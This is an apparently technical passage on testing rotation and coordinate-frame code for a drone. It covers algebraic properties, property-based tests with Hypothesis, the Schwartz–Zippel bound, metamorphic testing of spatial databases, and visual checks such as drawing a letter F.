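The cross product is worth testing separately because programs use it to find which way a surface faces, and they can easily give it the wrong vectors. *Grassmann* (Collin, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a programming language for linear algebra, gives a two-dimensional example. Two vectors with coordinates (2, 0) and (0, 2) span an area of 4. If those coordinates belong to axes turned by 45°, with the first twice as long, the true area is 8, but the formula still returns 4. If the axes were only turned, the area would be correct, so checking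 it would not reveal that the program had used the wrong frame.

A function can satisfy all four properties and still do nothing useful. If the drone's code returned the identity matrix for every heading, it would pass the checks on distances, RᵀR = I, the determinant and cross products. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) measured how much this weakness matters in ordinary software by planting eight bugs, one at a time, in a program that stores data in a search tree. Checks that the program always produced a valid tree missed five of them. He notes that a program that always returned an empty tree would pass these checks. Checks on the relationship between inputs and outputs did better, and the remaining three properties are of that kind.

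### There and back

Converting the obstacle's position from camera to map coordinates and back must return (1, 2, 5). If f is the conversion to map coordinates and g is the reverse, then g(f(p)) = p for every point p.

This check catches a common mistake in the reverse direction, computing Rᵀ·m − t instead of Rᵀ·(m − t), which puts the obstacle at (5.66, −6.54, −2) in the body frame instead of (5, −1, −2). It also catches a matrix that is transposed in only one direction. The two rotations then add instead of cancelling, and the obstacle comes back at (1.63, −4.83, −2), rotated 60° from where it started.

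The round trip passes whenever both directions share the mistake. If the function that builds the heading matrix returns Rᵀ instead of R, the outward conversion uses Rᵀ, the return conversion uses its transpose R, and the obstacle ends up exactly where it started. Sign errors also cancel if the code treats the camera's "right" as the body's "left" in both directions. Shared mistakes are likely because it is good practice to write the matrix once and use it everywhere.

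Hughes shows the same weakness with a function that reverses a list. Reversing twice must give back the original list, but a function that returns the list unchanged also passes this test. A single example, such as (1, 2, 3) becoming (3, 2, 1), would expose the faulty function.

The check is weaker still if the program uses a library to invert the matrix numerically, because any invertible matrix multiplied by its inverse gives I, even one that stretches. The pytransform3d documentation describes its validity check as multiplying R by its inverse, but the formula below it correctly uses the transpose, which does detect stretching.

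### One step or two

Converting straight from camera to map must give the same result as converting from camera to body and then from body to map. If the camera sits at a position s in the body frame instead of at the drone's centre, the two-step version is

m = R·(C·c + s) + t,

and multiplying this out gives the direct version, m = (R·C)·c + (R·s + t).

The usual mistakes are in the combined matrix and the combined shift. Multiplying in the wrong order, C·R, puts the obstacle at (15, 4.13, 0.77), about 1.5 m from the two-step answer. Adding s + t without rotating s causes a much smaller error, about 5 cm for every obstacle when the camera is 10 cm in front of the drone's centre and the drone is heading 30°. That is too small to notice on a map, but a numerical comparison of the two routes catches it.

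If R is wrong or C has a missed sign, both routes contain the same error and agree. In ROS, the comparison can hardly fail, because the library computes the direct conversion by chaining the individual steps. The comparison is a real test only when the direct conversion comes from a separate source, such as a measurement of the camera's pose in the map.

### Combining quaternions

The last property concerns programs that store rotations as quaternions. Multiplying two quaternions and then converting to a matrix must give the same result as converting each one and multiplying the matrices:

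R(p·q) = R(p)·R(q).

Let p be the drone's 30° heading and q a 10° dip of the nose. If the program uses flipped quaternion multiplication with the usual conversion to a matrix, the two sides of R(pq) = R(p)·R(q) place the obstacle 22 cm apart. This is also the first property that can catch a heading matrix transposed in both directions, which the round trip misses. Suppose the conversion returns Rᵀ but the multiplication is Hamilton's. Transposing reverses the order of a product, so the left side becomes R(q)ᵀ·R(p)ᵀ and the right side R(p)ᵀ·R(q)ᵀ. These differ unless the two rotations commute, so a test with two level headings would miss the error. Any test of this property would also miss a transpose after the conversion, as in `R.T @ b`, because the conversion itself is right.

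The property is also good at finding typos. Cook's typo changes the combined rotation on the left side of the equation, but not the pure heading or the pure dip of the nose on the right. A reviewer can therefore expose it by testing two simple rotations together.

### Two mistakes that satisfy everything

Now suppose that the program returns transposed matrices and also uses flipped multiplication. Write R′(q) = R(q)ᵀ for its conversion and p ⊗ q = q·p for its multiplication. Then

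```
R'(p ⊗ q)  =  R(q·p)ᵀ             by the two definitions
           =  ( R(q)·R(p) )ᵀ      because correct code has the property
           =  R(p)ᵀ·R(q)ᵀ         because transposing reverses the order
           =  R'(p)·R'(q)
```

The program satisfies the property exactly for every pair of quaternions. It also satisfies the other six, because R(q)ᵀ is a rotation matrix too. But if the drone's quaternions follow the convention sheet, the code places the obstacle at (13.83, 0.63, 1), the same 5.1 m error as before. In the nose-down case from the previous section, it places the obstacle at (9, 2, 15) instead of (11, 2, 5), ten metres too high.

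No other equation of this kind would help. Sommer and colleagues show that changing the sign of a quaternion's last three numbers converts one multiplication into the other and leaves the rest of the algebra intact, so every general law that holds for Hamilton's quaternions has an exact counterpart for the flipped ones. But the change does alter particular quaternions, turning i, j and k into −i, −j and −k. That is why they can tell the two apart with a known-answer test, which multiplies i by j and compares the product with the expected result.

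### Why consistency cannot fix a convention

The same argument applies to the choice of axes. Let G be any fixed relabelling of the axes, such as exchanging two of them or reversing one, and replace every rotation matrix R in the program with G·R·Gᵀ. The replacement is still a rotation:

- (G·R·Gᵀ)ᵀ·(G·R·Gᵀ) = G·Rᵀ·R·Gᵀ = I
- det(G·R·Gᵀ) = det(R) = 1
- (G·R₁·Gᵀ)·(G·R₂·Gᵀ) = G·(R₁·R₂)·Gᵀ

In the last line, GᵀG cancels in the middle, so products keep their order. If the program relabels its points in the same way, distances, round trips and chains also work as before. Checking a property that doesn't refer to a particular direction therefore can't distinguish the relabelled program from the original.

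For the drone, let G be the mirror S, which reverses the second axis of every frame. The camera's y axis now points up, the body's points right and the map's points south. The drone's position becomes (10, −4, 3), and the heading matrix becomes S·R·S, which equals Rᵀ. So the transposed heading matrix is correct for a program whose y axes point the other way. The obstacle comes out at (14.83, −5.63, 1), which is correct if y points south. If the autopilot treats y as north, it places the obstacle 11.3 m too far south.

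The determinant of a conversion shows only whether its two frames have the same handedness. All the frames in this program are left-handed, so every conversion has a determinant of +1, just as it would if they were all right-handed. The check caught the missed sign of "left" because that mistake mirrored one frame and not the others.

Other fields have equivalent problems. In an electricity network, the angles that describe the alternating voltages are relative to an arbitrary reference. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) notes that changing the reference shifts every angle but leaves the differences and the power flows unchanged. A check on the flows therefore can't show which reference a program used. In *NOETHER*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive software tests from a program's mathematical structure, which they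 also used to predict a class of planted faults that certain tests would miss. The prediction held for the programs within its scope. Knowing about such blind spots in advance helps a tester decide where to look for other evidence.

Biologists face the mirror-image problem when they reconstruct a molecule's shape from a list of which parts are close together. Kurczynska, Kania and colleagues (2016), in *Applying PyRosetta molecular energies to separate properly oriented protein models*, explain that the same distances between atoms fit both a protein and its mirror image. For chromosomes, *Reconstructing diploid 3D chromatin structures from single cell Hi-C data* computes a determinant from the positions of the first three chromosomes and mirrors the models whose determinant has a different sign. The models then all have the same handedness, but it could be the wrong one.

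Determining the true handedness requires information besides the distances. *Hybridized distance- and contact-based hierarchical structure modeling* uses the fact that most helices in proteins are right-handed. Researchers imaging molecules with an electron microscope can also tilt the specimen and compare the two images. *Tilt-Pair Analysis of Images from a Range of Different Specimens* describes this method as very reliable for determining handedness, even with lower-quality data.

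For the drone, the outside fact is a known-answer test. The program needs at least one, but checking the properties reduces the number required. If the multiplication is Hamilton's and the conversion to a matrix satisfies the quaternion property everywhere, then the conversion either always returns the identity or equals G·R·Gᵀ for some fixed rotation G. Excluding mirrors, there are 24 ways to relabel the axes, and 23 of them are wrong. Three of the wrong ones pass the level, north-facing test from the previous section and two pass the nose-down test, but none passes both.

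### Which errors each property catches

The next table assumes that the test inputs can reveal the error and that both directions use the same matrix, except where noted. The distance check shares a column with the RᵀR = I check, and the determinant check shares one with the cross-product check, because the checks in each pair give the same results here.

| Error | Distances, RᵀR = I | Determinant, cross products | There and back | One step or two | Combining quaternions | Known answers |
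|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's typo in the matrix | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Sign of "left" missed in both directions | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Quaternion conversion returns Rᵀ | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Conversion returns Rᵀ and multiplication is flipped | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
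| Rotation transposed only on the way to the map | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| C·R instead of R·C in the direct conversion | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Drone's position left out in both directions | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The properties are still useful, even though the last column makes them look unnecessary, because a known answer covers only the positions somebody worked out. If the code goes wrong only at headings above 180°, a north-facing test won't reveal it, but a property can be checked at thousands of headings.

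A reviewer who knows no algebra can state three of the seven properties. Objects must be as far apart on the map as they really are, converting there and back must change nothing, and converting in one step must give the same result as converting in two. Checking distances also checks that RᵀR = I, provided the test uses enough pairs of points.

The determinant check can also be stated without mathematics. Seen from the drone, the tree is to the left of the obstacle, so on a map seen from above, the turn from the obstacle to the tree must be anticlockwise. If the code gets the sign of "left" wrong, the turn is clockwise. This test also replaces the cross-product check, at least for finding mirroring errors. The quaternion property is harder to test without mathematics. It is easy to say that two turns made one after the other must match the combined turn, but writing the test requires knowing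 which function multiplies, which one converts and in what order they take their inputs.

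## Testing on random and transformed inputs

A program can check a property at thousands of headings, and it can choose the headings too. In a property-based test, the programmer states a property once and a tool generates inputs, looking for one that breaks it. Hypothesis is an open-source property-based testing tool for Python. Its developers have published a collection of 28,928 Hypothesis tests from 1,529 code repositories.

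### A random test for the drone

Suppose the drone's program has a function `camera_to_map` that takes the drone's quaternion (q₀ first), its position and a point in the camera frame. The test below checks that the conversion is a rotation plus a shift and not a mirror image:

```
import numpy as np
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number     = st.integers(-1000, 1000)
quaternion = st.tuples(number, number, number, number).filter(any)
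position   = st.tuples(number, number, number)

@given(q=quaternion, t=position)
def test_camera_to_map(q, t):
    q = np.array(q) / np.linalg.norm(q)
    origin = camera_to_map(q, t, (0, 0, 0))
    A = np.column_stack([camera_to_map(q, t, axis) - origin
                         for axis in np.eye(3)])
    assert np.abs(A.T @ A - np.eye(3)).max() < 1e-9
    assert np.linalg.det(A) > 0
```

The lines above `@given` are the generator, which describes the valid inputs. The quaternion can be any four whole numbers that aren't all zero, and the position can be any three whole numbers. The function below `@given` is the property. It scales the quaternion to unit length, then runs the orthogonality and determinant checks from the previous section.

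By default, Hypothesis tries 100 inputs. It stops sooner if there are fewer possible inputs, and it replaces any that the generator's filter rejects. When an input fails, Hypothesis stops searching and starts shrinking, which means trying simpler inputs to find one that still fails. It then runs the simplest failure once more to check that it is repeatable.

One example in the Hypothesis documentation tests whether x + y equals y + x for decimal numbers. The test fails on −10 and "nan" ("not a number"), a special value that isn't equal even to itself. Hypothesis then looks for simpler inputs that still fail. It replaces −10 with 10 and then with 0, and the test fails both times. The test passes when it replaces nan with 0 or infinity, so it keeps nan and reports 0 and nan. In *Property-based testing in Python* (2026), de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues plant a bug that makes an addition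 function subtract whenever x is above 10,000. Hypothesis reports x = 10001 and y = 1, which shows exactly where the bug starts.

Shrinking is even more useful for rotations, because a reviewer can learn very little from a failure at (−731, 208, 94, −566). If the drone's code contains Cook's typo, the simplest quaternion that fails is (0, 0, 1, 1). For that input, the faulty matrix turns the body's "up" axis into (0, 0, 0), so the third column must be wrong. Since q₀ and q₁ are both zero, the only nonzero product of two different components is q₂q₃, the one missing from the printed formula.

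Whatever the input, the test catches the sign error in "left" but not a transposed rotation, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Drawing rotations evenly

Generating random orientations the obvious way, by drawing heading, tilt and roll each evenly across its range, produces too many steep ones. If no orientation is favoured, the drone's nose is equally likely to point at any part of a sphere around it. The areas within 10° of straight up or straight down make up 1 − cos 10° = 1.5% of the sphere's surface. A tilt drawn evenly between −90° and 90° falls within 10° of one end 20/180 = 11% of the time, about seven times too often.

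One remedy is to draw the sine of the tilt evenly between −1 and 1, since slices of a sphere with equal height have equal area. A simpler one, which Cook uses in *Converting between quaternions and rotation matrices*, is to draw four independent numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting quaternion:

```
q = rng.normal(size=4)
q = q / np.linalg.norm(q)
```

The probability density of the four numbers is proportional to exp(−(q₀² + q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)/2). It depends only on the quaternion's length, so every direction in four dimensions is equally likely. Turning the drone by a further fixed rotation multiplies q by a fixed unit quaternion, which doesn't change its length. The turned orientations therefore have the same distribution as the originals, so no orientation is favoured over another.

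The whole numbers in the drone test don't spread rotations evenly in this sense. They fill a four-dimensional cube whose corners are twice as far from the centre as the middles of its faces, which makes quaternions near (½, ½, ½, ½) up to 16 times as likely as those near (1, 0, 0, 0). However, Hypothesis can shrink whole numbers. If the test instead draws normal numbers from a random seed, Hypothesis can shrink only the seed, which doesn't make the rotation simpler.

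How evenly the random inputs are spread matters when measuring how often or how badly a program goes wrong, but hardly matters when looking for a mistake in a formula.

### Why a few inputs are enough for a formula

Every entry of the rotation matrix is a polynomial in the quaternion's components. If a typo turns an entry into a different polynomial, the difference between the two is also a polynomial, and the wrong formula gives the right result only where that difference is zero. The Schwartz–Zippel bound limits how often this can happen on random inputs.

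Let D be a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, and let d be its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. Draw each variable independently and evenly from a finite set S containing |S| numbers. Then

P(D = 0) ≤ d / |S|.

With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, we group the terms of D by powers of one variable x. Let k be the highest power, and let E be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies xᵏ. The degree of E is at most d − k. We draw values for the other variables first. By the bound for fewer variables, E is zero at those values with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't, D becomes a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and at most k of the |S| possible values of x make it zero. The two probabilities add up to at most d/|S|.

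For Cook's typo, D = 2q₃(q₂ − q₁), which has degree 2. There are 2,001 whole numbers from −1000 to 1000, so the typo goes unnoticed on at most 2/2001 of the draws, or about 0.1%. This bound is nearly exact, because D is zero only when q₃ = 0 or q₁ = q₂, which happens on 4,001 of every 4,004,001 draws. Scaling the quaternion to unit length doesn't change where D is zero, because it only divides D by a positive number. For this typo, AᵀA differs from I whenever the entry is wrong, so the drone test has the same 0.1% chance of missing it on one draw. On two draws the chance is about one in a million.

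Similarly, a formula of degree d in cos θ and sin θ that isn't zero everywhere has at most 2d zeros in a full turn. The difference between the drone's heading matrix and its transpose is a multiple of sin θ, which is zero only at 0° and 180°. A test at a heading chosen at random from the 360 whole degrees therefore has a 2 in 360 chance of missing a transposition.

Strictly, the bound doesn't cover Hypothesis, which doesn't sample inputs evenly and is designed to try edge cases such as zeros. With 100 inputs, this makes little practical difference.

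The more serious limitation is that the bound covers only inputs and assumes that the check distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The drone test won't detect a transposed matrix even with a million random headings.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* measured how much a weak check can miss, using an air traffic control simulator with 12 sets of property tests. The study made 366 small changes to the code, one at a time. The property tests caught three that the hand-written tests had missed, while the hand-written tests alone caught 64. One property test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies. Changing a speed in a table from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24% narrower, although the test allowed only 6%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same code and the same wrong speed. When the expected value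 came from the published flight procedure instead, the test caught eight more of the 46 changes to that part of the program. An earlier bug in the simulator had made an aircraft fly a well-shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. The property tests also missed this bug, because they checked only the order of the pattern's legs.

A separate implementation can supply a full expected answer for every random input. Comparison with a trusted implementation was the most common kind of property among 367 tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified, at 30%. For the drone, SciPy can play that part:

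```
b = np.array([c[2], -c[0], -c[1]])
expected = Rotation.from_quat([q[1], q[2], q[3], q[0]]).apply(b) + t
```

This catches a transposed rotation at once. But these two lines have to use the right conventions, including the minus sign for "left" and the fact that SciPy stores q₀ last. It makes sense to test the reference on the north-facing and nose-down cases before relying on it for random ones.

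### Where random inputs run out

The polynomial argument fails as soon as the code has branches, because a mistake may then affect only a small part of the input range. If it affects a share p of the inputs, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For some orientations that often get special treatment in code, p is tiny:

| Orientation | Share of evenly drawn rotations | Chance that 100 draws include one |
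|---|---|---|
| Within 1° of a half turn | 1.1% | 67% |
| Nose within 1° of straight up or down | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| Within 1° of level | 0.0076% | 0.8% |
| Within 1° of no rotation | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

The third row is awkward because a drone spends most of its time close to level, and a test that draws rotations uniformly almost never produces the near-level orientations that matter most in use.

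The last row matters for code that turns a gyroscope reading into a small rotation. The usual formula divides by the angle of the turn, so it divides zero by zero when the drone isn't turning, unless the programmer has added a branch for that case.

When the nose points straight down, heading and roll both turn the drone about the same vertical line, so only their difference affects its orientation. A program that recovers the heading from the matrix normally uses the first two entries of the first column, cos(heading)·cos(tilt) and sin(heading)·cos(tilt). Both are zero at a tilt of 90°, so the code needs a special case. Hypothesis is unlikely to find it unaided, because its edge cases are special numbers, like 0 or infinity. For quaternions with whole-number components, the nose points straight down when q₀ = q₂ and q₁ = −q₃, which happens about once in four million uniform draws. The programmer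 has to target this case, for example by choosing the tilt from a short list such as −90°, −89.99°, 0°, 89.99° and 90° while the tool varies the heading and roll. Drawing each angle separately covers rotations unevenly, but it lands near vertical more often than drawing rotations uniformly, coming within 1° on 1.1% of draws.

A property can also be too strict at such points. Suppose a nose-down drone has a heading of 30° and a roll of 0°. A program that recovers a heading of 40° and a roll of 10° has the right orientation but fails a round-trip test on the angles. Cook's first random test was also too strict. It converted ten random quaternions to matrices and back, and six came back at a distance of 2 from the original, as far away as possible. The code had returned −q instead of q, which represents the same rotation. Cook fixed the test by giving every random quaternion a positive first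 component.

The next problem was rounding. The repaired test showed errors between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴, but further random testing found errors of about 10⁻¹⁰, and Cook eventually constructed an input that made the program take the square root of a negative number. For example, the code computes q₁ from the square root of a sum that should equal 4q₁². If q₁ is 10⁻⁷, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the sum becomes an error of about 10⁻¹⁰ in q₁. If q₁ is below roughly 10⁻⁸, rounding can make the sum negative. Only about one random rotation in 20 million has a component that small, but the rotation of a level drone has two components equal to zero.

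Any test on decimal numbers therefore has to allow some error, and the tolerance affects which bugs it can catch. If a test compares the obstacle's map position with the right one and allows 10 cm, it misses Cook's typo on about 11% of random rotations. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, it misses practically none. Testing a few more random rotations makes up for the difference, but it doesn't help if the tolerance is larger than the error ever gets. Forgetting to rotate the camera's 10 cm offset, as in the previous section, never moves the obstacle by more than 20 cm, so a test that allows 25 cm never catches it.

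### Changing the input in a known way

A metamorphic test runs the program twice, the second time on an input changed in a known way, and checks that the output changes accordingly. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either run.

Deng, Mang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Logic Bugs in Spatial Database Engines via Affine Equivalent Inputs*, used this idea on databases that store points, lines and areas and answer questions about them, such as which lines pass through which points. Their tool fills a database with shapes and counts the pairs for which some relation holds, for instance "covers", "crosses" or "overlaps". It then applies the same random affine map to every shape,

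p → A·p + b,

where A is any invertible matrix and b is a shift, and asks the question again. An affine map can rotate, shift, stretch, skew or mirror the shapes. Because it is invertible, two shapes share a point after the map only if they shared one before, and lines stay lines. The count must therefore stay the same. The researchers used only whole numbers in A and b, so that rounding in their own map wouldn't cause false alarms.

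In one case, PostGIS, a popular spatial database, wrongly reported that the line from (0, 1) to (2, 0) does not cover the point (0.2, 0.9). After an affine map moved the line to run from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the point to (0.9, 0.9), PostGIS gave the right answer. PostGIS loses precision when it shifts a line to the origin, and the second line already had an end there. Deng and colleagues say the usual reason their method works is that, as here, the two inputs follow different paths through the code and only one path has the bug.

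Random shapes seldom touch or contain one another, so the tool derived many of its shapes from existing ones, for example by taking a shape's boundary. In one-hour trials, purely random shapes produced 9,913 suspicious results and the mixture of random and derived shapes produced 2,366, but the mixture exposed more distinct bugs.

Over four months of intermittent testing, the tool found 34 previously unknown bugs in PostGIS, DuckDB Spatial, MySQL and SQL Server, or in a geometry library that PostGIS and DuckDB Spatial share. Developers confirmed 30, of which 20 produced wrong answers and ten caused crashes. The researchers worked out by hand that the other methods they considered would have missed 14 of the 20 wrong-answer bugs. Comparing PostGIS with MySQL would have exposed four, but would also have raised false alarms where the two systems define a function differently. Comparing PostGIS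 with DuckDB Spatial would have exposed one at most, because both get the same wrong answers from the shared library. The SciPy comparison carries the same risk if the drone's code calls SciPy.

The rule doesn't hold for every query:

- Skewing can change which neighbour is nearest. From the origin, (0, 1) is closer than (2, 0). The map (x, y) → (x + 2y, y) moves the first point to (2, 1) and leaves the second where it is, so the second is now closer. Rotating, shifting and uniform scaling are safe.
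- A query that widens a shape by a fixed distance gives a different result if the map comes first. A one-metre margin around a point is a circle, and stretching turns it into an ellipse.
- Data on the curved surface of the Earth don't follow flat geometry, so the argument doesn't apply directly.

Thirteen of the 20 wrong answers involved collections that mix points, lines and areas, and six involved empty shapes, so most had little to do with coordinate arithmetic. The study is therefore good evidence that transformed inputs reach neglected special cases, but weaker evidence that they catch sign errors. Like the drone's properties, the rule can't detect a consistent mirror image, such as when a database swaps x and y in everything it stores.

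The drone's code needs changes that name a direction:

| Change to the input | Required change in the obstacle's map position | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Drone moves 3 m east | moves 3 m east | drone's position not added |
| Level drone turns 90° to its left | offset from the drone goes from (a, b) to (−b, a) | rotation transposed |
| Drone level and facing north, object 1 m further right in the camera frame | moves 1 m east | sign of "left" missed |

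In the original example, the obstacle's horizontal offset from the drone is (4.83, 1.63), so after the turn it must be (−1.63, 4.83). Code with the transposed matrix turns the offset to the right instead. All three tests work with random obstacle and drone positions, and a reviewer can confirm each one by turning around in a room. However, the new offset must come from the rule in the table, not from the program's own rotation function.

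### How many planted faults such tests find

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) is the largest study of its kind. Ravi and Coblenz collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis, sorted the properties into 12 kinds, and ran mutation testing on 40 projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many planted faults as a unit test, which checks hand-picked examples. Of the faults the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs.

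Projects have far more unit tests, however, and these found more faults in total. In the same research, which *Oracles That Cannot Fail* quotes, the two kinds of test together found 1,610 faults. Unit tests found 1,365 and property-based tests found 467. Only about 15% were found by both kinds, so neither could replace the other. The 76% is a share of the faults that property-based tests found. If it applies to all 467, the first 20 inputs exposed about 355 faults, or 22% of the total. Going up to 350 inputs raised the 76% to 96%, so running the property-based tests for longer would not have matched the unit tests' total.

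Ravi and Coblenz found that properties that check for exceptions (errors that stop a program), for whether an item is in a collection, or for the type of a result were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. That ranking helps little with the drone, because a wrong sign raises no exception and still gives three numbers of the right type. The 20-input figure probably applies better to the drone code. It comes from ordinary software with many branches, and the Schwartz–Zippel bound suggests that formulas need even fewer inputs, provided the property can detect the mistake.

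Quantum programs may be a closer comparison, since their operations are matrices that satisfy a complex-number version of RᵀR = I. *QuCheck* (2025) found that testing more properties clearly improved the detection of planted faults, but testing more inputs per property had only a weak effect (a correlation of 0.17). Checking a second property is likely to reveal more errors in the drone code, too, than testing another thousand rotations.

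Writing the generator takes more skill than stating the property. De Oliveira and colleagues found that 37% of 213 questions about Hypothesis on a programmers' forum were about generating inputs. For *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues interviewed mostly experienced users at the trading firm Jane Street. In ten of the 30 interviews, participants said property-based tests had found bugs that other methods missed, but users struggled to tell whether their random inputs tested the property well. A reviewer can get some idea of this by asking for a printout of the generated inputs as headings, tilts and rolls, and looking for a drone that is level, one that faces west and one that points straight down.

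## Drawing the result so that an error shows

Many people check geometric code by looking at a picture of its output. This takes no algebra, and one picture shows a whole scene, while a test may cover only one point. But several of the drone's mistakes don't show in ordinary pictures, so a reviewer has to choose drawings that would reveal them.

### What a picture leaves out

Suppose a program draws a drone as a cross with four rotors and an obstacle as a ball. The cross looks the same after a quarter turn or in a mirror, and the ball looks the same after any rotation.

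Even experts struggle to see a left-right flip in something as symmetrical as a brain. To test the mirroring check described earlier, Glen and colleagues flipped the anatomical scans of 90 of 178 people, chosen at random, and the check correctly classified all 178 as flipped or unflipped. Macaque brains are more symmetrical than human ones, and the check classified 17 of 19 correctly, but in seven cases the original and the mirrored version fitted almost equally well.

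A picture without perspective also loses depth. A view from above draws the point (x, y, z) at (x, y), so a point at (x, y, −z) lands in the same place. Electron microscope images of molecules have the same problem. According to *Helical reconstruction of amyloids in cryoSPARC*, a right-handed helix seen from one direction gives the same image as a left-handed helix seen from the opposite direction. In *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in the EMDB*, Li, Muñoz Pérez and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded measurements of all 2,025 helical structures in a public database with the structures' 3D maps. The most common error was a twist with the wrong sign. When the recorded twist and the map disagreed, the map could be the one that was flipped.

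People fill in missing depth without noticing. Dobbins and Grossmann (2010), in *Asymmetries in Perception of 3D Orientation*, showed six observers, including themselves, rotating wire cubes drawn without perspective. Each image fitted two cubes equally well, such as one tilted down and turning left or one tilted up and turning right. The pairing of tilt and turn varied at random, yet at first glance the observers saw the cubes from above more than 90% of the time. In a second experiment, observers watched one cube for 15 seconds and saw it from above about 70% of the time on average, though one had no overall preference and three saw it from above about 85% of the time. A box that the code has wrongly placed above the viewer can therefore look as if it is below the viewer.

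Adding perspective doesn't always help. In *Factors that determine depth perception of trapezoids, windsurfers, runways*, viewers of swinging trapezoids saw the longer side in front 74% of the time, and 97% of the time when the trapezoid looked like a runway, with its long side at the bottom.

### What went wrong with the rabbit

The rabbit under a lamp, described earlier, shows what happens when a viewer has nothing to compare a picture with. Geisler and colleagues give the faulty code, which in slightly shortened form is:

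```
lightDir   = normalize(lightPos - fragPos)
brightness = max(dot(lightDir, fragNorm), 0)
```

Here `fragPos` is a point on the rabbit and `fragNorm` is the direction its surface faces there. `normalize` scales a vector to unit length. Brightness is 1 where the surface faces the lamp and 0 where it faces away. The mistake is that `lightPos` is in the world frame, while `fragPos` and `fragNorm` are in the rabbit's own frame.

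Suppose the lamp is at (10, 0, 0) and a point on the rabbit's side is at (1, 0, 0), facing in the +x direction. While the rabbit's frame coincides with the world frame, the code correctly gives a brightness of 1. When the rabbit is turned halfway round, the point is at (−1, 0, 0) in the world and faces away from the lamp, so its brightness should be 0. The code still uses (1, 0, 0) for both the position and the direction and returns 1, so the side that should be dark is fully lit.

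Converting only the position doesn't fix this. The light direction is still (1, 0, 0), and so is the unconverted surface direction, so the brightness stays at 1. Positions and directions also need different conversions. If the rabbit moves five metres, its points move with it, but the directions its surfaces face don't change. Graphics programs add a fourth number to each vector, 1 for a position and 0 for a direction, so that the shift applies only to positions. Geisler and colleagues call this a common source of errors, particularly for beginners.

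A single picture of the turned rabbit looks plausible because a lamp could be on that side. A reviewer can expose the bug by turning only the rabbit and keeping the lamp and camera still. If the code is correct, the bright patch will move across the rabbit's fur instead of staying on the same spot.

### An F on the ground

For the drone, the reviewer can draw a letter F, which looks different both in a mirror and after a half turn. An A or an H looks the same in a mirror, and an N or an S looks the same after a half turn. People recognise turned letters easily. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged 60 pairs of images, each showing either a letter and a turned copy or two different letters. They made no mistakes, even with Armenian and Malayalam letters. None of the pairs contained a mirrored letter, so it helps to print a normal F beside the drawing.

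The nose-down test case, with the drone at (10, 4, 10), gives a result that is easy to judge, because the top of the camera's picture points north and its right side points east. An F that looks normal to the camera must therefore look normal on a map with north at the top. These lines compute the letter, with `q` built from a heading of 90°, a tilt of 90° and no roll:

```
F = [(0, 2, 10), (0, -2, 10), (2, -2, 10),
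     (0, -2, 10), (0, 0, 10), (1.5, 0, 10)]
points = [camera_to_map(q, (10, 4, 10), p) for p in F]
```

Joining the points in order draws an F four metres tall, flat on the ground below the drone. Each of the seven mistakes from the earlier test cases changes the result:

| Code | Seen from above | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | upright F below the drone | 0 m |
| Rotation transposed | a line, 10 m south of the drone | 8 to 10 m |
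| Turns in the wrong order | a line, 10 m north of the drone | 8 to 10 m |
| Sign of "left" missed | backwards F below the drone | 0 m |
| Quaternion order wxyz read as xyzw | F flipped top to bottom | 20 m |
| Cook's typo in the matrix | a short line below the drone | 0 m |
| Degrees used as radians | F turned by 27°, 4.5 m off | 0.2 to 2 m |
| Drone's position not added | upright F at the map's origin | −10 m |

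A transposed rotation and a wrong order of turns both stand the letter on its edge, so it looks like a line from above. Cook's typo also produces a line, but by squashing the letter flat. Leaving out the drone's position doesn't change the letter's appearance, so the picture must also mark the drone's known coordinates to reveal that mistake.

The drawing software can also mirror the result. Images usually have their rows numbered from the top, and a plot that treats the map's y axis the same way puts north at the bottom. The reviewer can catch this by writing "N" and "E" at known map coordinates, without using the code under test. The plot also needs the same scale on both axes.

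Small errors remain hard to see. On a map 20 m wide and 1,000 pixels across, the earlier 22 cm error from applying turns in the wrong order spans only 11 pixels. A numerical test finds such an error easily.

### Labelled axes and a second view

A flat F looks backwards from above if it is mirrored or if the viewer sees it from behind. The swapped quaternion order causes the second by putting the F above the drone with its back towards the viewer. A side view distinguishes the two cases by showing the F at 20 m. It also exposes code that gets only the sign of the height wrong, an error that is invisible from above.

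Labelled axes help distinguish the two causes. RViz, the usual 3D viewer for ROS, draws a frame as a red x axis, a green y axis and a blue z axis. It can also show each frame's name and draw an arrow from a child frame to its parent. In a right-handed frame, the 90° turn from the red axis to the green axis is anticlockwise when looking from the tip of the blue axis towards the origin.

But these axes can look right when the code is wrong. RViz builds them from a position and a quaternion, and a quaternion can't represent a reflection. If the drone's code gets the sign of "left" wrong when converting the obstacle's position, RViz still draws normal axes, with the obstacle on the wrong side of them. It is safer to run the camera's origin and the tips of its three axes through the code under test, then draw the results. With that sign error, the axis labelled "right" points out of the drone's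 left side.

### Turning the drone on the spot

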